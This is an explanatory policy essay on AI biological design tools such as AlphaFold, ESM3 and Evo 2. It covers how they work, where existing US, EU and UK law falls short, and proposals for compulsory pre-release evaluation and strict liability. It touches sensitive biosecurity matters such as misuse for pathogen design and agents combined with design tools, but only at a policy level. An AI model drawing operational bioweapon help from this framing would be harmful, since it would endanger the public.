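# Compulsory Evaluation and Strict Liability for Biological Design Tools

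## What biological design tools are

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological material. Researchers use these tools to develop vaccines and cancer therapies, search for new drugs and predict the likely effects of changes in a gene. The same abilities could help someone design a toxin or a pathogen (a virus or organism that causes disease), so some researchers and policymakers want binding legal rules for the riskiest tools.

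The usual definition comes from Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which described tools trained on biological data that "can help design new proteins or other biological agents". Read narrowly, this definition excludes tools that only predict, but Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, applied it to AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Other writers prefer the broader name "biological tool", and Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, extends it to platforms that automate laboratory experiments. Anyone drafting a statute must decide which tools to cover, since a definition limited to tools that generate new sequences would miss some that biosecurity researchers worry about.

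### What goes in and what comes out

Proteins carry out most of the functions of a living cell. Each is a chain of smaller units called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and write DNA as a string using only four letters. A design tool learns from large collections of these strings, often together with measured shapes and properties.

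A structure prediction tool uses a protein's sequence to predict its three-dimensional shape. The best known is AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind. A biologist who has found an unfamiliar enzyme in a soil bacterium can enter its sequence and see roughly how the enzyme folds before doing any laboratory work on its structure. The latest version, AlphaFold 3, also models how proteins fit together with one another and with other kinds of molecule. Teran (2026) points out in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* that this helps in designing medicines.

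Protein design works in the opposite direction, with the user stating what the protein should do and the tool proposing a sequence that might do it. Sandbrink's example is a protein that dissolves, tolerates heat, is easy to produce and attaches to a chosen receptor (a molecule to which other molecules bind). RFdiffusion3, which the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released in December 2025, does this kind of work. It runs about ten times faster than its predecessor, according to Teran's spring update, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026).

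Genome modelling tools work on DNA. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, can estimate what a change in a stretch of DNA would do. Many of a patient's genetic variants are harmless, and a geneticist could use these estimates to pick out the few that deserve a closer look. The model can also continue a stretch of DNA with new sequence, much as a text model continues a sentence, although Teran notes that the Evo models' output needs guidance and filtering to be meaningful.

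There are other kinds of tools besides these three. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, lists 1,196 models released since September 2024. Nearly half design or analyse proteins or small molecules such as drug candidates. A smaller group predicts properties of pathogens, such as whether a virus will resist a drug. Only a minority are of high concern to biosecurity specialists. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools for their Global Risk Index. They rated 13 as high concern and marked another 15 for case-by-case follow-up, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which describes a monitoring platform RAND is now developing from the index.

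### How they differ from general-purpose models

A biological design tool handles a narrow range of questions and outputs sequences, coordinates or scores. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, handle many kinds of task. These language models are trained mainly on text and produce plain-language text on almost any subject. Until recently, using a biological design tool well took both biological and computing skill, because the user had to choose the right tool, prepare the input, write scripts and make sense of technical output.

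Biological design tools differ from general-purpose language models in subject matter, but the underlying technology may be the same. Some design tools are language models that work with protein or DNA sequences instead of sentences. Sandbrink counts these as design tools because their output is mostly genetic sequences.

In his 2023 paper, he argued that each class posed a different danger. Language models would lower the barriers to misuse and let more people reach existing capabilities, because they explain difficult science and could guide people through established laboratory work. Design tools would mostly help those who were already capable, such as state programmes and well-funded groups. They would raise what he called the "ceiling of harm", because they might let these groups create pathogens worse than any known today. He expected the two effects to reinforce each other once people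 used both kinds of tool together.

This was a hypothesis about where the technology was heading. Sandbrink wrote that the design tools of the time could create only proteins with relatively simple, single functions, and he called their risks less defined than those of language models. In the same year, Moulange and colleagues found no publicly recorded attempt to cause harm with a design tool.

Since then, people have begun to use the two classes together. An agent is a general-purpose model equipped with memory and software tools to carry out a task over many steps. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models as agents. Many scored at or near 80% when asked simply which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question was set in a realistic research scenario. The researchers also asked agents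 to run a protein model called ESM3 on green fluorescent protein, a glowing protein used as a laboratory marker. The agents could operate ESM3, but most did not do so correctly every time, and many failures came from mishandled data.

The researchers call these "toy tasks". An agent that can start a program and give it the right file removes one obstacle for a novice, but this falls short of giving the novice a design that works. Still, agents are clearly making biological software easier to use. Teran reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can now operate this software from a researcher's general instructions, and that in April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model with a plug-in that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. OpenAI gives access to it only through a programme for trusted users.

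Combining AI agents with biological design tools makes it harder for lawmakers to set rules for evaluation and liability. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, warns that an agent and a design tool together may have capabilities that evaluating either alone does not reveal. A design tool could therefore pass its own evaluation and still be dangerous when used with an agent. Liability also becomes harder to assign, because the harm would involve products from two developers who may never have dealt with each other.

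### Who builds them, and how they release them

Biological design tools come from a much more scattered group of developers than the leading general-purpose models, which a handful of rich companies build. Universities produce the great majority of the models that Epoch AI could document, followed by research institutes and companies. Developers include the University of Washington, the Arc Institute, large firms such as Google DeepMind, and start-ups such as EvolutionaryScale, which made ESM3 and now belongs to the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub. The spread is partly due to cost, since most of these tools need far less computing power to train than a leading language model.

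Companies are far more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI classes as notable, on grounds such as citations or the developer's standing. This must be partly because the group includes general-purpose language models. The survey also captures little of what drug companies build for their own use, and it identifies the developer's organisation or country for only about 72% of models. It does show that the field is international. The United States and China account for most of the models, and 29% of those with known developers came from organisations in more than one country.

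How a developer releases a tool matters as much to the legal debate as who built it. A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model on their own computers. The developer cannot monitor its use or recall the copies. The alternative is managed access, in which the developer gives the tool only to vetted users or lets people use it only through a monitored service.

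Academic biologists have good reasons to publish. Moulange and colleagues say that free access to code, data and methods drives modern science because it lets other researchers reproduce and check results. Halstead traces open publication to strong norms of openness in biomedical research, and says that the vast majority of cutting-edge biological tools are open source.

Epoch AI's database gives some reason for caution about that claim, since only about 23% of its models have open weights, while 58% come with the code needed to run them and 46% with their training data. But Halstead was describing the leading tools, whereas the database includes hundreds of minor models known only from a paper. A language model also extracted most of the entries, without a full human check. Models without open weights are not necessarily closely guarded. Only 3.8% of models are available solely through an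 online programming interface, and where both code and data are public, a competent group could often train an equivalent model. Some commercial developers keep their best work private. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company, gives outsiders no access to its latest models, and Teran expects private datasets to widen the gap between open and closed tools.

Published weights also make fine-tuning possible, which means training an existing model further on new data. This is usually far cheaper than the original training. A laboratory might take a model that has learned general patterns from millions of proteins and fine-tune it on a few thousand enzymes to predict which ones will survive an industrial process. About one in five models in the Epoch AI database (253 of 1,196) were made by fine-tuning, and 58 of those are based on ESM-2, a family of protein models. Epoch AI cautions that further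 training can undo some of the safeguards that a developer built into an open model.

The tool someone uses may therefore differ from the one its original developer tested. Legislators who require evaluation have to specify whether each altered version needs a new evaluation, and those who impose liability have to specify whether the original developer is liable for versions that others altered.

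### From a digital design to an organism

A design tool produces information. Several steps, taken by different people, lie between the making of a tool and a physical organism:

1. A developer gathers biological data and trains a model on it.
2. The developer releases the model, either by publishing its weights or by offering it as a service.
3. A user runs the model and obtains a design, which at this point is a computer file.
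4. A DNA synthesis company, or a laboratory with its own equipment, makes physical DNA to match the file.
5. Laboratory workers use the DNA to produce the biological material and test whether it behaves as the model predicted.

Harm to the public would also require an accidental or deliberate release. The last two steps on the list take equipment, materials and practical skill. Teran describes the gap between what AI can compute and what a laboratory can carry out as a significant constraint, although automated laboratories that accept remote orders may narrow it.

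Policies act at different points along this chain. Compulsory evaluation would apply between the first and second steps, while the developer can still hold the model back. Managed access controls who reaches the third step. DNA synthesis screening applies at the fourth. It means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. Screening covers dangerous orders whether or not the customer used AI, and people who argue that the tools themselves need only light regulation often cite it. Liability applies after the harm, though its supporters hope that the prospect of paying damages will change what developers do at the first two steps.

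### Three legal terms

Pre-release evaluation means testing a model for specified dangerous capabilities before anyone outside the developer can use it. Epoch AI distinguishes this from a risk assessment, in which a developer thinks through possible misuse or consults experts without necessarily testing the model. Few developers do either. Developers reported a risk-related evaluation for 2.3% of the models in the survey, and most of those are large language models.

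Negligence is liability that requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is negligent. But if the driver was sober, attentive and within the speed limit, and the cyclist swerved without warning, a negligence claim will probably fail, however bad the injury.

Under strict liability, the defendant's care makes no difference. In many legal systems, a demolition firm that uses explosives must pay for the neighbours' cracked walls even if it followed every precaution. The neighbours still have to show that the blast caused the cracks. Causation could be hard to prove for a design tool, because many people act between the release of a model and any injury.

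Contract terms complicate both forms of liability. Moulange and colleagues observe that virtually all open-source licences contain clauses that free the developer from liability for misuse, and they conclude that any liability regime would have to be reconciled with that practice. Such a clause is an agreement between the developer and whoever downloads the model, so it probably could not bind a member of the public who fell ill and had never seen the licence.

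One proposal would legally require developers of the riskiest biological design tools to have them evaluated before release. Another would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm to which a tool contributes, and require insurance so that victims can be compensated. Opponents of both proposals favour lighter rules. The two sides disagree about how mature the threat is, whether evaluations can detect it, whether the law on nuclear accidents (which makes a plant's operator pay regardless of fault) is a good model for liability, and how much binding rules would burden research.

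## What the law requires of these tools today

At the end of 2026, hardly any law requires developers of specialised biological design tools to test them for dangerous capabilities or report those capabilities to a government. American federal policy is voluntary, and the frontier AI laws of California and New York apply only to general-purpose models trained with far more computing power than leading design tools. The European Union's AI Act might cover a few of the largest tools, but the European Commission's guidance suggests that it does not. Britain relies on guidance. The main change is that European product liability law covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, except open-source software supplied non-commercially.

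General law still applies to these tools. The main American statute on biological weapons makes it a crime to knowingly develop such a weapon, or to knowingly help a foreign state or an organisation do so, whatever software is used. A developer who publishes a tool for ordinary research lacks that knowledge and so does not commit this crime. Victims of an accident or attack could also sue for negligence.

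### The American reporting rule and its repeal

The United States briefly had a rule aimed partly at these tools. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large AI models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Models counted if their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them, exceeded a threshold. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data.

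According to *Risky Business*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, a lower figure made sense for biology because design tools need less computing power. Even so, 10^23 was high for the tools of the time. Moulange and colleagues calculated that training RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source model of protein structure, took at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations, about 270 times fewer than the threshold. The training took four weeks on eight graphics processors and would have cost about $10,000. The largest version of ESM3, the protein model that Lee and colleagues gave to their agents, took about 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold, according to Hopkins (2025) in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*. The rule could therefore cover the biggest protein models while missing well-known smaller ones.

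A company above the threshold had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for a system's flaws and dangerous uses. Until the federal standards agency, NIST, issued guidance on such testing, this requirement covered any tests the company had run on certain subjects, including whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to obtain. The order did not require companies to run those tests in the meantime.

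The wording also fitted design tools poorly. Biden's order defined a dual-use foundation model as one with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across a wide range of contexts. RoseTTAFold has 130 million parameters and one main use. Commerce could have answered that the interim threshold applied to "any model" trained mostly on biological sequences, even one outside the general definition. But the order required "companies" to report models, whereas it required companies, individuals and other organisations to report large computing clusters. Universities, which produce most design tools, could have argued from this difference that they did not have to report their models.

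In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). The proposed text used only the higher threshold, and the bureau left biological models above 10^23 to "a separate survey". The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms, exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters.

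Public comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, along with many others, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He did not replace its threshold for biological models.

The president signed a new order on advanced AI in June 2026, but it concerns cyber attacks and does not mention biology. Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 5 June, the director of the National Security Agency decides which AI models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A protein design tool has no advanced cyber capabilities, so it would not qualify even if its developer volunteered. The order also states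 that this part of it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Federal agencies therefore cannot rely on this part to impose such a requirement, though Congress could still create one by statute.

Export controls might also apply to design tools, but their reach is uncertain. American law requires a licence to send certain sensitive goods and information abroad. Moulange and colleagues reported in 2023 that the Commerce Department's rules exempt most software posted publicly on the internet, but the State Department's rules have no such exemption for information published online. Commerce also exempts the results of "fundamental research", a term whose meaning is unclear. If the exemption for public software extends to model weights, a developer might need a licence to send a tool privately to one foreign laboratory but not to publish it for everyone.

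### California and New York

California enacted the first of the two state laws, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", defined as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text quoted in the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

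A specialised biological tool does not meet this definition. ESM3's largest version used about a hundredth of the required compute, and its training data and output both concern proteins. The compute threshold would exclude it even if covering every known family of proteins made a model general. The statute counts expert-level help with making a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk only when the help comes from a frontier model.

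Legislators narrowed the bill before they passed it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the final version excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The amendments also raised the revenue threshold for "large" developers, which have extra duties, from $100 million to $500 million. They removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the California Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions each year. The legislature would therefore have to act again to bring biological tools within the law.

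The developers that SB 53 does cover must disclose certain information. For example, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. They do not need the state's permission to release a model.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's statute page, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Its definitions closely follow California's. *The RAISE Act* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) lists the same requirements of broad training data, general output and adaptability, along with the threshold of 10^26 operations. The Act therefore treats a protein or genome model the same way California's law does.

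New York's Act also excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). If a start-up connects a commercial language model to a set of protein tools and sells the combination as an agent for biologists, neither the start-up nor the laboratories that made the protein tools are frontier developers. The language model's developer must publish a transparency report, but only on its own model. The Act requires nobody in this example to examine the combination, although it may be more dangerous than the agent or the protein tools alone.

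California's law may cover life sciences models built from large language models. GPT-Rosalind comes from a company that already trains frontier models, and the law counts compute from both the original training and later fine-tuning. Such a model could pass 10^26 operations even if the biological part of its training used little compute. Its developer might still argue that a model specialised in biology is not designed for general output.

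Congress may override some of these state laws. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan discussion draft that would create a federal AI framework and temporarily displace certain state laws. Trump had already issued an executive order on federal pre-emption in December 2025, according to Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026). Losing the California and New York laws would change little for developers of specialised biological tools.

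### How the EU AI Act classifies models

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It also has a separate list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, but biological design is not on it. A design tool's position therefore depends mainly on the rules for general-purpose models, which work in three steps:

1. The model must be general-purpose. Under the Act this means that it shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's guidelines add an indicative test: the model took more than 10^23 operations to train, and it can generate language, or images or video from text.
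2. The model must fall outside the research exemption, which covers models that developers create and put into service solely for scientific research and development. If it passes both steps, the developer must keep technical documentation and share information with regulators.
3. The strictest duties apply if the model also poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this above 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate models below that figure. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

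A model must first qualify as general-purpose before it can count as a systemic risk, however dangerous it may be. Hopkins argues that this requirement leaves biological models outside the rules. The largest of them exceed 10^23 operations, but the guidelines' test also requires language "in the form of text or audio", or images or video. Developers of biological models may reasonably conclude that the Act does not apply to them. She finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of the European rules. The Act lists biological sequences among the types of input and output that the Commission should consider when designating a model as a systemic risk, and the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models treats biological attacks and accidents as systemic risks.

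Hopkins proposes two ways for the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, to close the gap by interpretation. The first is to declare that protein and DNA sequences are a language, since the guidelines do not expressly limit "language" to human language. This reading is possible but strained. The guidelines refer to natural language in their examples, and although Hopkins is right that they are not exhaustive, a developer facing a fine would have a good argument that "language" has its ordinary meaning.

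Her alternative relies on another paragraph of the guidelines, under which a model that fails the indicative test may still count if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality. She points out that ESM3 works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins, and that users can feed the output of one biological model into another to do things neither could do alone. The first point has some force, since the Act's definition is based on generality and has no language requirement. The second would bring in too much, because almost any scientific program produces output that another program can use. Narrow tools could then count as "general" merely because they can be combined with other programs.

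Even if the AI Office accepted either reading, the effect on today's tools would be modest. ESM3's largest version used about a tenth of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so its developer would have to document the model but would have to carry out safety evaluations only if the Commission designated it as posing systemic risk. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the main documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. For a large open model such as Evo 2, designation would therefore matter far more than the "general-purpose" label.

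NTI took a different view, writing that the EU's disclosure rules for generative AI include biological design tools. But its article treats the 2023 American order as still in force, so it predates the Commission's 2025 guidelines. Hopkins's reading, from November 2025, takes those guidelines into account, so it is safer to rely on.

The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, addresses biosecurity after the design stage, mainly through checks on sales of synthetic DNA and related products. It will not be binding unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

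### European liability law

The AI Act does not provide compensation for people who are harmed. In 2022 the Commission tried to address this separately by proposing an AI Liability Directive, which each member state would have had to write into its own legislation. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but the proposal made this easier. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases they would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the system did. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it foresaw no agreement. The proposal could have helped people harmed through a design tool prove causation, although much of it concerned systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk.

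In 2024 the EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI software, counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. Injured people must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Where technical or scientific complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link if the claimant shows that it is likely. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract, so disclaimers in software licences would not defeat a victim's claim.

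For design tools, the most important exception is for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university laboratory that publishes a protein model without charge would normally be exempt. If a company then builds that software into a product it sells, the company can be liable for the software's defects, while the laboratory stays exempt. A start-up that gives away a model's weights to attract customers for a paid service is harder to classify, because the free release is arguably part of its business.

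Commercial developers could still have a strong defence, because the victim must show that the tool was defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A tool that helps a malicious user design a toxin may have worked exactly as its developer intended. The victim would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect safeguards against such use, and few legal standards for design tools now support that argument. A law requiring evaluation before release could create such a standard, since courts must presume a defect when a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Developers also have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict it. The directive does not require developers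 to carry insurance.

### Guidance and a new laboratory in Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its existing measures on AI and biology are advisory. The government's 2024 guidance on DNA synthesis screening is for companies that supply DNA, not for developers of design tools. Ministers are now considering whether to legislate on such screening, and whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions that hold large collections of genome data, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. Intervening in these partnerships could affect how developers obtain training data.

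In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money. According to the official description, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that a separate £65 million will pay for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures.

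The government's description of the new lab mentions no power to make a developer submit a model for testing or delay its release. The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation and would need legislation to gain such a power. The same funding package gives another £120 million to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, but the institute also depends on developers' cooperation. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes a broader strategy of setting up institutions outside government departments to study and monitor AI. The lab may well learn a good deal about design tools through voluntary access, which Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, has agreed to provide, but developers can refuse it.

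## The case for compulsory evaluation before release

The best-known argument for a legal duty to evaluate these tools is *AI and biosecurity*, published in *Science* in August 2024. In it, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues asked governments to require testing of the most advanced biological models before release, and to restrict access to a model if the results called for it. The ten authors are public health and legal specialists, most of them at Johns Hopkins and Stanford. Three also co-wrote the paper that introduced Evo, the forerunner of Evo 2, so the proposal comes partly from people who work on the tools.

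Bloomfield and colleagues accepted that the models of the time might be unable to contribute much to a pandemic. The models produced only rough approximations of bacterial genomes, lacked good data on pathogens and needed laboratory work to confirm their output. But Bloomfield and colleagues expected the missing data to become cheaper and more plentiful, and they wanted rules in place before that happened. Co-author Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thought that biological risks from AI could appear within 20 years and perhaps much sooner (Pillay, 2024, *AI Could One Day Engineer a Pandemic, Experts Warn*).

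### Why supporters want a legal duty

By August 2024, 175 people had signed a set of voluntary commitments on AI and protein design, including a promise to evaluate models before releasing them. Two of the *Science* authors signed as supporters, but they and their co-authors still thought that promises would fail because of how academic science works. Researchers are under pressure to publish quickly, and a team that stops for a month of safety tests may lose credit for its result to a rival. Few developers are experts in biosecurity, so they may not recognise a dangerous capability. There is also no standard test, so each team would have to invent its own, and outsiders could not easily compare the results.

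The record so far fits this argument. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, cites an Epoch AI review of about 370 biological models. The review found that fewer than 3% of the accompanying publications documented any safeguard, such as an evaluation, access controls or the removal of risky training data. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of those models probably pose little danger, so their developers had little reason to discuss safeguards. A figure for the high-concern tools alone would be more informative.

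The lack of a standard test is also an awkward argument for compulsory evaluation, since a law cannot sensibly require a test that nobody has devised. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that government experts design the tests and update them often. A statute could at least settle who has to produce the tests, though whether they would work is a separate dispute.

Their argument about weights applies regardless of academic habits. Nobody can recall published weights, so the period before release is the last time a regulator can act on every copy. Within weeks of Evo's release, for example, other scientists had retrained it on a type of data its developers had deliberately left out. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that oversight must account for later fine-tuning.

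Supporters also want the duty to apply regardless of who funds the research. Governments often regulate science by attaching conditions to grants, but these would not cover a company like Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold with its own money. Bloomfield and colleagues expect industry's share of leading biological models to grow as training becomes more expensive. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would use funding conditions as well, making federal contracts, grants and cloud computing credits depend on basic safety requirements. Those conditions would cover many of the American universities that build design tools and, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, would not have to wait for legislation.

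Bloomfield and colleagues support compulsory DNA synthesis screening but do not think it is enough, because people with the right skills might produce dangerous material without a screened order. This weighs against the argument that governments should concentrate on screening because a dangerous design is harmless until someone makes it.

### Precedents in medicine and biology

Bloomfield and colleagues point out that governments already regulate research in other fields. Their examples include rules on laboratory animal welfare, human-subjects research, dual-use research and drug trials. Each example supports part of their case, but none concerns software.

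Human-subjects rules require an independent committee to approve a study before it begins. The committee considers the risks to participants and whether they have given informed consent. Such a study has a known group of participants, a written plan and an end date, but a protein model has none of these. The people at risk are the general public, who never agreed to take part, and the harm might come years later from a user whom the developer has never met. Still, the precedent shows that scientists can accept independent review before they start work, and most now regard it as normal.

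Oversight of "dual-use research of concern" is closer in subject. The term covers a small share of life-science research that has real benefits but could be misused to cause serious harm. Specialists have spent years judging whether proposed experiments might make a pathogen more dangerous, and Bloomfield and colleagues want to apply that experience to AI models. However, those specialists review a particular experiment on a named pathogen in a laboratory they can inspect, while a developer cannot list in advance everything that users will ask a model to do. American dual-use oversight has also relied mainly on conditions attached to federal funding, so it has largely left out work funded in other ways, a gap the proposal is supposed to close.

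The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires human trials that support a drug's approval to meet ethical standards, including trials that private companies pay for. Companies comply because they cannot sell the drug without the FDA's approval. A university needs no approval to post a protein model online, so Congress would have to create an approval requirement. Unlike the ban on selling untested drugs, that requirement might also face a First Amendment challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code, and a developer forbidden to publish a model could argue that it also protects the model's weights.

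Bloomfield and colleagues briefly mention what may be their best example, the Federal Select Agent Program. Laboratories in the United States that handle live Ebola virus must follow it rather than rely on their own judgement about safety. The program covers listed pathogens and toxins, and it applies to companies as well as universities. It shows that Congress can regulate dangerous biological work directly, without using grants or drug approvals. However, a similar scheme would be harder to enforce for software, because anyone can copy a file, while an inspector can count the vials in a freezer.

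### How the statute would work

The *Science* proposal is a short article and not a draft bill, but it describes most of the stages that an evaluation law would need:

1. **Coverage.** The law would apply to a narrow class of models, defined by how much computing power and what kind of biological data went into training them. Regulators could adjust the definition as the technology changed, within limits.
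2. **The agency.** Congress would give a federal agency the power to require an independent evaluation before release. The agency would design the tests with the US AI Safety Institute, which the government has since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
3. **The tests.** Evaluators would check whether the model could plausibly help make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, or escape immunity and medical treatment. Because some direct tests would be dangerous in themselves, evaluators could use harmless substitutes. For a robotic laboratory system, they might see whether it could make a benign microbe without human help.
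4. **The thresholds.** Officials would decide before testing what result counts as a meaningful increase in capability. In the robotic example, the threshold might be the percentage of steps that the system completes on its own.
5. **The decision.** If a model crossed a threshold, officials could limit access to it or require the developer to offer it only through a monitored online service. They would start from a presumption in favour of openness.

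If thresholds are set in advance, developers know which results would lead to restrictions, and officials cannot invent a reason to block a model they dislike. It is also harder for officials to explain away a worrying result after a developer has spent millions on training. The presumption toward openness means that officials would have to justify any restriction, so a model that gave an unclear result would presumably be released without restrictions, although the article does not discuss that case. It also does not specify a deadline for the agency, a route of appeal or a penalty for developers who release a model without testing it.

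Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would have Congress turn CAISI, which now tests models only when developers agree, into a regulator that could write binding rules and impose civil fines. Developers would have to keep records of their tests, repeat the tests after major updates, and ensure that other experts could reproduce the results. Developers of the leading design tools would also have to document a risk assessment before publishing weights or allowing unrestricted fine-tuning.

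Their list of what to test shows why it is difficult to write one law for every kind of model. They want evaluators to check whether a model can produce usable laboratory instructions and whether it can help non-experts with skills that normally take practice to learn. Both tests suit chatbots, but a protein model that outputs coordinates can do neither, so it would pass however dangerous its designs were. The list also covers the design of more harmful pathogens and ways around existing biosecurity controls, which are more relevant to design tools. Regulators would need a separate set of tests for these tools and, as the Frontier Model Forum's warning about agents implies, another for combinations of chatbots and design tools.

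Supporters also disagree about who should do the testing. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that CAISI evaluate leading design tools, including non-commercial ones, with help from other agencies and from AI safety institutes abroad. It does not make release conditional on the results. CAISI could start now with tools whose weights are public, although it is too late to hold those back. CSIS also noted that the administration had proposed cutting CAISI's budget. A Belfer Center proposal would have the government license private auditors to enforce biosecurity safeguards, but only for frontier models.

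A national law would apply to foreign developers only if they released their models in that country. Bloomfield and colleagues thought the United States was a good place to start. Of the 59 publications on biological models they examined, 58% had at least one American author, as did 18 of the 20 models trained with the most compute. They wanted other countries to adopt similar rules, but did not want leading countries to weaken their evaluations for the sake of uniformity.

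### Applying the thresholds to four tools

A statute's effect depends heavily on which models it covers. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest starting with two kinds. The first is models trained with very large computing resources, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large quantities of biological sequences or structures. The second is models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that are not widely accessible, such as new data linking the genetic sequences of viruses to traits that could let them cause a pandemic.

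They took the 10^26 threshold from President Biden's 2023 order, but not its lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models. Four well-known tools show how much the choice matters.

The compute figures for RoseTTAFold and ESM3 are those quoted earlier from Moulange and colleagues and from Hopkins. The figures for AlphaFold 2 and Evo 2 are estimates. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on 128 processor cores. Each core can perform roughly 6 × 10^13 operations a second at most, which gives an upper limit of about 7.5 × 10^21 operations. Researchers commonly estimate training compute for models like Evo 2 as six times the number of parameters times the number of units of training data. The largest Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so the estimate is about 2.2 ×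 10^24 operations.

| Tool | Training compute (operations) | Above 10^23? | Above 10^26? | Sensitive, restricted data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | At most 3.7 × 10^20 | No | No | No |
| AlphaFold 2 | At most about 7.5 × 10^21 | No | No | No |
| ESM3 (largest) | About 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Evo 2 (largest) | About 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |

The older threshold covers ESM3 and Evo 2 but not the two structure prediction tools. These results do not depend on precise estimates, since even the upper estimate for AlphaFold 2 is only a thirteenth of the threshold. The *Science* criteria cover none of the four. Even Evo 2, the largest, would have needed about 45 times as much compute to reach 10^26. If the largest biological training runs doubled in size every year from Evo 2's level, they would take five or six years to reach it. The data criterion does not apply either, because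 all four tools were trained mainly on public collections of proteins or genomes.

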